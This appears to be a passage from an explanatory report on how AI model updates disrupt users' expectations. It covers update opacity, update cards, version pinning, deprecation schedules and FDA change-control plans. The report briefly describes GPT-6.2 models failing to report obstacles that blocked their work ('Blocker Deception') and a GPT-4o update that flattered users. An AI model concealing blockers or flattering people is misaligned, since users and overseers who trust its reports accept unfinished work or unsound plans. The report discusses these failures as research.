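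The most important gap is in evidence from people. Bansal and colleagues' players worked with scripted errors, not those of a model trained to be compatible. The later papers measured flips on recorded data and did not test whether users made better decisions. Fewer flips should usually help, but it also matters whether users can learn where the remaining errors occur. Suppose one update adds six errors per 100 objects, all on a kind of object that the player can recognize, and another adds two at random among the objects on which she trusts the model. At first, the six errors cost her 120 cents and the two cost her 40. Once she learns to compute those six objects herself, they cost her only 24 cents, but the two random errors still cost her 40.

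Yan and colleagues found that focal distillation removed flips at about the same rate whether an image was easy or hard to classify with confidence, so the remaining flips were probably no easier to anticipate than before. An experiment could test how much this matters. It would give experienced users either an ordinary update or a compatible one of similar accuracy, and compare their decisions as they relearn where the model fails.

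## Does telling users what changed repair their expectations?

Compatible training reduces the number of new errors but rarely removes them all. Users still have to find the remaining new errors, and they may keep working around old ones that the update fixed. A developer could help by telling them what changed.

### What is update opacity?

A doctor enters a patient's symptoms and history into a diagnostic system, which suggests a disease. After an update, she sees a second patient who matches the first in every relevant way, and the system suggests a different disease. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses a case like this to introduce update opacity, which occurs when even experts can't say why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input.

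Inference opacity is a more familiar problem, in which nobody can say why a single version of a model produces a particular output from a particular input. An explanation of the second diagnosis might list the symptoms that counted most, but the doctor still wouldn't know why the earlier version had given a different diagnosis for the same symptoms. *Update Opacity* (2026) adds that update opacity depends on context, including the user's role and the time available. An engineer with a week to compare the versions might explain a change that remains opaque to a doctor with a patient waiting.

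Hatherley argues that update opacity leaves users unable to judge which version is right. They may follow the new one because they are tired or assume that newer means better. Even the more reliable version can be the wrong one to follow for some kinds of patient. In the earlier hospital example, the old classifier made 50 errors, all on younger patients, and the new one makes 20, all on elderly patients. The two versions therefore disagree about 70 patients. The new one is right about 50 of them, or 71%, but wrong about the other 20, who are all elderly.

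Hatherley also expects users who don't understand an update to take longer to correct their mental models. This is plausible, but Hatherley offers no experiment comparing them with users who do. The players in the assembly-line game learned Marvin's new errors without knowing why it had changed. They needed to know where it failed, and knowing the reason for a change helps with that only if users can infer the new errors from it. If the doctor hears that the developer retrained the classifier mostly on young adults, she can guess that it may have become worse with elderly patients. Hearing that it now gives more weight to blood pressure would help her much less.

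### Is this a double standard?

Human experts also change their minds without explanation, so it is unclear why AI should be held to a stricter standard. A specialist may give different advice on similar cases a year apart, and medical bodies revise their guidelines for reasons that many doctors never learn.

Hatherley replies that unexplained changes cause trouble wherever they occur. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, advice on protective equipment for hospital staff changed often and without clear reasons, which left doctors confused and distrustful. But Hatherley thinks AI deserves more concern, because a doctor can ask a colleague to explain a change in advice, and human experts tend to be more stable than models, whose answers can change dramatically after a small update. People are also prone to accept automated advice without checking it, and one system can affect millions of decisions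 at once.

Some of these differences are less clear than others. Scale separates AI from an individual specialist but not from a guideline, which also reaches many doctors at once. People can also invent reasons for their decisions afterward. Being able to ask a colleague questions seems more important, because she may point to a new trial or a symptom she overlooked last time, which the doctor can check.

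### What should a notice include?

The benefit of a notice depends on what users learn from it. For example, the earlier update raises Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% and leaves 15 errors, all on small circles or large objects. The player has been computing only the small circles, and a full notice would let her recognize exactly which objects Marvin now gets wrong. The table shows her earnings in cents per 100 objects, using the game's payoffs.

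| What she learns | What she does | Errors still on small circles | Errors moved to large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Computes the small circles | 320 | 20 |
| Marvin has changed and is now 85% accurate | Drops her old rule and accepts everything | 100 | 100 |
| Which objects Marvin newly gets wrong | Computes those and the small circles | 320 | 260 |
| All the new failures and all the fixed ones | Computes only what Marvin now gets wrong | 340 | 340 |

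The bare notice gains her 80 cents if the errors have moved but costs her 220 cents if they haven't, and she can't tell from the notice which has happened. If they have moved, a list of the new failures is worth 240 cents, and adding the fixed failures is worth another 80. A developer who expects users to read only a few lines should therefore put the new failures first.

Hatherley suggests issuing an update card with each new version to report changes in the model's accuracy, training data, biases and error boundary. The doctor's card might read: "Younger patients: 100% correct, up from 83%. Elderly patients: 97% correct, down from 100%." She could then stop reviewing younger patients and save $30,000, as in the earlier calculation.

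Eyuboglu et al. (2024) show how a developer might find the contents of such a card. They compare commercial image-recognition services before and after updates and list the kinds of image on which each service improved most and least. This matters, for example, to a newspaper whose service has become worse at recognizing the historic photos in its archive.

Update cards have several weaknesses:

- **Length.** The Mistral update described earlier lost 248 problems that the old version had solved. Nobody could study such a list, so someone would have to group the failures. As with descriptions of a fixed model, a few groups may leave out most of the errors.
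- **Frequency.** Hatherley points out that cards become impractical if a system changes every other day. Users who have to keep reading them may also become overloaded.
- **Missing answers.** A developer can list new failures only where the right answers are known. Hatherley gives the example of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which has no universally agreed definition or diagnostic test.

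Hatherley also objects that a card describes a model's general performance without explaining why its reasoning changed. Update opacity therefore remains, but the doctor in the example benefits from the card without learning anything about how the classifier reasons.

### Explaining the difference between two versions

An explanation could describe how the model's reasoning changed. Hatherley proposes bi-factual explanations, which compare two things that both happened. The doctor might read: "The old version relied mainly on the patient's earlier admissions. The new version gives more weight to her kidney test." Many current tools instead give hypothetical explanations, such as how much more a rejected borrower would have had to earn to get a loan.

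Researchers have done little work on this kind of explanation, and it could easily mislead. Explanation tools usually approximate a model's reasoning from outside, so they can give a plausible but false cause. Hatherley cites research in which such tools gave reassuring explanations even for untrained models. The real cause of a change may also have no medical meaning. Retraining a network from different random numbers can change its answers, as the experiments with image classifiers showed. A tool could still report that the kidney test now counts for more, and the doctor might take this as a medical reason to prefer the new answer. Even an accurate explanation doesn't show which version is right, and it gives her more to read.

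Hatherley concludes that until better remedies exist, models simple enough for people to follow may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions. With a small decision tree, the doctor could compare the old and new rules line by line and see what had changed. She would still need patients' outcomes to learn where the new rules fail.

### Showing both versions

A developer can also keep the old version running and show users both answers. In the hospital example, the doctor could accept the advice whenever the versions agree and review the 70 patients on whom they differ. The reviews would cost $7,000 and leave no wrong decisions, compared with $20,000 for accepting all of the new version's advice. This works so well only because the two versions share no errors. If both were wrong about a patient in the same way, she would see agreement and accept the mistake. If she had no reliable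 way to review a case, she couldn't resolve the 70 disagreements.

No published experiment appears to have given experienced users a list of an update's new failures and then measured their decisions. The closest evidence is the experiment by Solomon and colleagues, which had 280 people correct a ball-collecting agent and also compared ways of showing them what had changed. The agent gained points for blue and green balls and lost them for red balls, lava and each step it took. After each round of corrections, the software replaced the agent with the one from a ready-made set that best matched the corrections so far.

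Three groups watched the old and new versions of the agent play side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board it had just corrected, one on a random board, and one on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. A fourth group only read that the agent had been updated, and it had to continue with the new version.

The researchers judged each update by the agent's average score on 18 boards. When an update was harmful, people who saw the board with the biggest difference correctly rejected it 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the board they had just corrected did so only 42.0% of the time, so they kept most of the harmful updates. Judging from the test statistic, each figure is based on about 70 to 80 choices. The test overstates the certainty of the result because it treats these choices as independent, although one person could make several. But a gap of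 about 31 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Replaying the corrected board helped people judge that board. When the update had improved play there, people who saw the replay chose correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for people who saw the biggest difference. But an agent can improve on the case a user complained about and get worse elsewhere, so a developer who demonstrates only the repaired case may give a false impression. People's satisfaction ratings did little to reveal this problem, averaging 4.98 for the corrected board and 4.90 for the biggest difference, which was not a significant difference.

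People who saw the biggest difference between versions also ended up with better agents. They averaged 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 for people who saw a random board and 8.11 for those who got only the notice. The notice-only group couldn't refuse a bad update, so its low score suggests that letting people compare versions and keep the old one can be valuable. It doesn't show that the notice misled anyone.

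Finally, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a round for a bonus. Among those who had seen the biggest differences, people who chose the agent had better agents than those who chose themselves. The other groups showed no such pattern. This is some evidence that seeing the biggest differences improved reliance, but participants made only one decision about the whole agent, whereas a doctor has to decide about each patient.

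The method may also be hard to use outside a game, because the researchers had to know how well each version scored on every board to find the one with the biggest difference. A single striking example can mislead users. If a new version gains 10 points on one board and loses 1 point on each of the other 17, it is worse on average, but the user sees only the 10-point gain. Solomon and colleagues recommend combining familiar cases with revealing ones.

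People who compare versions for themselves may reach contradictory conclusions. In the diary study by Mohanty and colleagues, ten users of the Civil War photo website knew that a new face recognition model was available but had no details. One thought it focused on the eyes and the shape of the nose, another on facial hair, and a third on hairstyle. One believed it could read words on the photos. Some thought the old model was slower, apparently because it returned many more results, although both took the same time. The researchers suggest letting users share what they find, which could expose some of these disagreements but might also spread a mistaken theory.

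### Do notices change trust or decisions?

A simple notice can raise people's trust considerably. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) had 300 people judge an AI's labels for pictures of shapes or animals. Half the pictures showed familiar things, such as a circle or a cat, and half showed obscure animals or invented shapes. The AI correctly labelled eight of the first ten pictures, two of the next ten and eight of the last ten. Participants got no feedback, but they could spot the AI's mistakes on the familiar pictures.

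Before the last ten pictures, some participants read an apology, a denial, a promise to do better or a statement that the AI's model had been updated. Others read no message. Each message also acknowledged that the reader's trust had fallen and expressed hope that they would trust the AI again.

During the bad run, average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. After the last ten pictures, people who had read about an update rated their trust about 0.7 points higher than those who had not, after adjustment for earlier trust. Their average trust was also higher than after the first ten pictures, when the AI had been just as accurate.

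In this experiment, the AI had improved, so the notice pushed trust in the right direction. But some participants said they had assumed that an updated model would be more accurate. That assumption would be dangerous after a harmful update, which the experiment did not include. Pareek and colleagues compared the messages only by their effect on stated trust, so the results don't show whether the notice helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

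Wang and Yin also told people about the update, which changed only the AI's explanations. Each explanation highlighted the two details that counted most toward a recommendation. In a loan experiment with 394 people, the old explanations used details that most people consider irrelevant, such as the month when a borrower opened a first credit account. For one group, the new explanations used income, credit score and loan size instead. Satisfaction rose by 0.38 standard deviations more in that group than in a group whose explanations stayed the same. When they reversed the change with another 412 people, satisfaction fell by 0.39. The effects on stated trust were less clear.

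These results support Hatherley's concern that a plausible explanation can reassure people without making the advice better. Among participants who had understood the old model well, those who noticed a bigger change in the explanations tended to think the model had become more accurate. Wang and Yin suggest highlighting what has changed in an explanation and saying why, but they did not test this.

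However, people did not reliably change how they used the advice. Biswas and colleagues warn that stated beliefs and reliance need separate attention, because people may change what they say about an AI without changing how they use it. If people's beliefs don't change, a running summary of the new version's results might help. If their beliefs change but their decisions don't, they may need to see more clearly how the update affects those decisions, for example through a notice listing which patients the doctor no longer has to review.

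## How are updates handled in products people rely on?

A notice helps the doctor only if it reaches her before she relies on the new version, and she can compare the two versions only while the old one is still running. AI companies offer advance notice and continued access to the old version to developers more often than to chat app users.

### Who can stay on an old version?

Developers build products on a model by sending it requests through an API, a connection between programs. Each request names a model. Developers can use a name with a date, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, which normally refers to one fixed version until the company retires it. Programmers call this "pinning". A name without a date may later refer to a newer version. In 2024, OpenAI switched the name gpt-4o from the version released in May to one released in August. Products that used the undated name got a different model,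 although their developers had changed nothing.

Developers can't always tell which kind of name they have. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) gives the API names of OpenAI's latest models as gpt-6.2-astra and gpt-6.2-sol, neither of which contains a date. In *Clarification needed*, a developer on OpenAI's forum asked whether gpt-5-mini would keep working after the dated version shut down, and which model it would then point to. OpenAI's schedule now lists both names for shutdown on the same day.

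Chat users have less control, because the company decides which models appear in the app. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, while developers kept their access, according to Gend's *OpenAI Retires Older GPT Models*. VentureBeat reported that one API version, chatgpt-4o-latest, would also end that month. This was an undated name for the version used in ChatGPT. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* lists retirement dates for Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and OpenAI lists them for its own dated versions.

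| How people used GPT-4o | End of access |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | February 13, 2026 |
| OpenAI's API, undated "latest" version | February 2026 |
| Microsoft Azure, standard service | March 31, 2026, with automatic upgrades from March 9 |
| OpenAI's API, versions dated August and November 2024 | January 14, 2027 |

Developers who had pinned a dated version could therefore keep it 11 months longer than ChatGPT's users. Some may be able to keep it even after the shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity.

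The doctor, who uses a product that another company built, is in neither group. She keeps the old model only if that company pinned it, and she may not know whether it did.

### How much warning do developers get?

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialized versions. Previews may get only two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten these periods. GPT-5 got six months' notice, and its first version will have lasted just over 16 months when it shuts down on December 11, 2026. The dated versions of GPT-4o got only three months' notice, although they seem to be neither specialized nor previews.

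Other companies have had similar arrangements. In 2025, Anthropic promised developers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. Google offered both stable and "latest" model names, and gave two weeks' notice by email before switching a "latest" name to a newer model.

A deprecation notice usually recommends a replacement, but the replacement may not last long. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed gpt-image-2 as the replacement for older image models. By November, gpt-image-2 had a shutdown date of February 10, 2027. A developer who followed the June recommendation would have to change models twice in about eight months.

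Providers also differ in what happens on a model's shutdown date. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for April 2026* warns customers of its data platform that requests naming a retired model will fail. Azure's automatic upgrades keep the product running on a newer model. A failed request is worse for anyone who needs an answer that day, but it forces the developer to choose a replacement and gives her a reason to test it. After an automatic upgrade, the product may look the same to users but make different errors than before.

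Developers are also losing a way to make replacement models more compatible, because methods like MUSCLE require training an adapter for the new model. OpenAI's self-serve platform will stop accepting similar training jobs from its remaining customers on January 6, 2027, and existing adapted models will shut down when their base models do.

### What do companies say about a new model's failures?

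Release notes mostly describe what a model is for and how to use it. For example, the GPT-6.1 Sol entry in OpenAI's developer release notes recommends the model for complex coding and professional work and lists its prices. Developers have to run tests to find out how the change would affect their own products. OpenAI advises them to send representative requests to the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost.

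A small test can easily miss new failures. In the hospital example, the new classifier fails on 20 of 1,000 patients, all of whom the old one classified correctly. A developer who compared the versions on 50 randomly chosen patients would have a 36% chance of finding none of these errors.

The companies' own tests have gaps too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, in limited internal use, failed in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests, added monitoring and gave users more control before restoring limited access. It could not have warned users about those failures in a release note, because nobody had found them yet.

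### What went wrong with GPT-6.2?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on November 17, 2026. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the models, covers this failure in a section called "Blocker Deception".

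This kind of failure can undermine a habit that used to work. Suppose a user gives an agent 100 tasks and checks the work only when the agent reports a problem. The old model gets stuck on ten tasks and reports nine, so she misses one failure. The new model gets stuck on only six but reports three, so she misses three. These numbers are invented, but they show how a more capable agent can leave her with more undetected failures.

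OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. Those instructions are part of Codex, not the model, so a developer who uses GPT-6.2 in another product may need to write her own. Pinning a model also doesn't keep all of a product's behavior the same, because a company can change the model's instructions or tools without changing its name.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers also saw the models get stuck in unproductive loops, stop before finishing a task and give confusing replies. OpenAI thinks some of these testers missed its last-minute improvements. Ten days after the release, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz still found mostly negative feedback. His *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) describes a model that solves extremely hard problems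 but struggles to work out what the user wants.

Such reports come from people who chose to comment, so they can't show how common the problems are. Some are about style. But stopping early matters for reliance, because a user who has learned to trust a model's report that a task is done will accept unfinished work.

### Why did people object to the GPT-4o changes?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing its name, and the model began to flatter people and praise bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later said that its routine tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery.

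People who asked GPT-4o to criticize a plan had some reason to be reassured if it found no serious faults. After the update, its approval was much weaker evidence that a plan was sound. They could not return to the earlier version themselves and had to wait for OpenAI to restore it.

The protests of August 2025 were harder to interpret. OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying subscribers within days. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that people complained about performance and price, but also described GPT-4o as a friend and its removal as a personal loss. The paper cites a study of the #Keep4o campaign that also found both practical dependence on the model and emotional attachment to it.

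Grief over a replaced model is a different harm from a mistaken belief about where the new one fails. A person can grieve for GPT-4o even if its replacement makes fewer errors in every kind of conversation. A programmer with no attachment to the old model may still lose a day's work because the new one fails on a task she had stopped checking.

Do and colleagues mainly studied the first kind. They collected 30 changes to AI companions on 19 platforms and examined Reddit posts from before and after each one. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts increased immediately afterward. Unless a change cut off access completely, the researchers included it only if there was evidence that users had reacted badly, so the study can't show how often updates upset people. It also didn't measure whether users relied on more wrong answers afterward.

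### Do ratings fall after updates?

*The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) looked for the effects of updates in 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character AI, an app for talking with invented characters. The reviews ran from May 2023 to September 2025, and about a quarter gave one or two stars. The study matched each review to the app version available at the time and compared each version's average rating with the previous version's.

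Ratings rose and fell from version to version, often falling more than they rose. Common phrases included "worse every update" and "bring back old C.AI". Angry and sad words were only slightly more frequent in negative reviews of versions whose ratings had changed sharply.

The researchers counted a change of more than 0.3 stars as sharp, but the average change was about that large. Chance could produce many changes of that size if some versions had few reviews. If two equally good versions each had 50 reviews, with a typical spread of 1.6 stars, their average ratings would commonly differ by about 0.3 stars.

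We can also learn little about mental models from the reviews. Some complaints, about poor memory and repetitive or worse conversation, clearly concern the quality of the AI's answers, but those about advertisements, login problems, content filters and missing features may not. A company can also change a model on its own computers without releasing a new app, so app versions don't necessarily match model versions. Munira and Manikonda did not follow individual users and note that they could not rule out other causes. They suggest that future work compare changes in ratings with the release notes.

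### How do medical regulators handle updates?

Rules for medical devices are stricter. In the United States, a company that wants to make a significant change to an authorized device normally has to go back to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since a change in the law in December 2022, it can instead get planned changes authorized in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA guidance completed in December 2024 recommends that a plan for an AI device contain three parts:

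1. A description of the changes the company intends to make.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update, including the results that a new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

The company can then release an update without another application if it stays within the plan and passes the agreed tests.

Whether this protects a doctor's mental model depends on the tests. Suppose the plan for her classifier requires at least 95% accuracy overall and in each age group. The old version made no errors on elderly patients, and she trusts the classifier with them. The new version makes all its errors on elderly patients, but it passes because its accuracy in that group is 97%. A rule that no group's accuracy may fall by more than one percentage point would have stopped the release, since accuracy on elderly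 patients fell from 100% to 97%.

The guidance does not require companies to test every update with doctors using it. For some devices that help doctors read scans, the FDA expects a reader study before the first authorization, in which doctors interpret scans with and without the AI. The study measures how well doctors perform with the device, but usually with doctors who are new to it. It doesn't show how an update would affect someone who has spent a year learning the old version's weaknesses. In 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts included the performance of the "human-AI team" among ten nonbinding principles for good practice.

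The law allows the FDA to require a plan to include suitable labeling, and notices if the device does not work as intended under the plan. The guidance recommends, but does not require, that a device's labeling mention the plan and describe changes as the company makes them. These descriptions need not identify the patients on whom the new version performs worse than the old one.

Canada accepts similar plans, and Japan introduced a comparable procedure in 2020. Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system that continues to learn after its release doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the company specified in advance and included in the original one. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation of capabilities and limitations up to date for companies that build on the models, but those companies may not pass it on to users. None of these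 rules sets a general limit on how many cases an updated model may get wrong that the old one got right.

### Should companies keep old versions available?

In the hospital example, the doctor does worse with the new classifier than with the old one if she keeps her habits, but better once she knows where it fails. Keeping the old version would prevent the worse result, but also the better one. If she could use both, she might do better still. The old version makes no errors on elderly patients and the new one makes none on younger patients, so choosing between them by age would remove all the errors and the need for reviews, although real models' errors rarely divide so neatly.

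Old versions can cost more to use than newer ones. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, compared with $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference can be larger for a whole task, since the newer model often needs fewer tokens. OpenAI also has to maintain each version and reserve computers for it. In its 2026 email *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI said it was retiring old models to improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler.

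Some old versions may also be unsafe. VentureBeat reported the argument of a critic named Terre, who thought GPT-4o was especially prone to flattering people and reinforcing delusions, and saw the campaign to save it as evidence of the problem. If so, letting people choose the old version would leave those most attached to it exposed to its worst fault. Older models may also lack newer protections against misuse. But a newer version isn't safer in every respect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI found the new models less resistant to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and adjusted what the models refuse to do.

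These costs are a good reason not to keep every version forever, but a weaker reason not to offer both versions for a limited time. The doctor could rely on the old classifier while seeing what the new one would have recommended, and so learn about the new one's errors without acting on them. Each outcome takes 30 days to arrive, so a two-week overlap would end before she had a full result for any patient. If she sees 1,000 patients a year, a six-month overlap would give her full results for about 400 patients, including about eight of the new errors.
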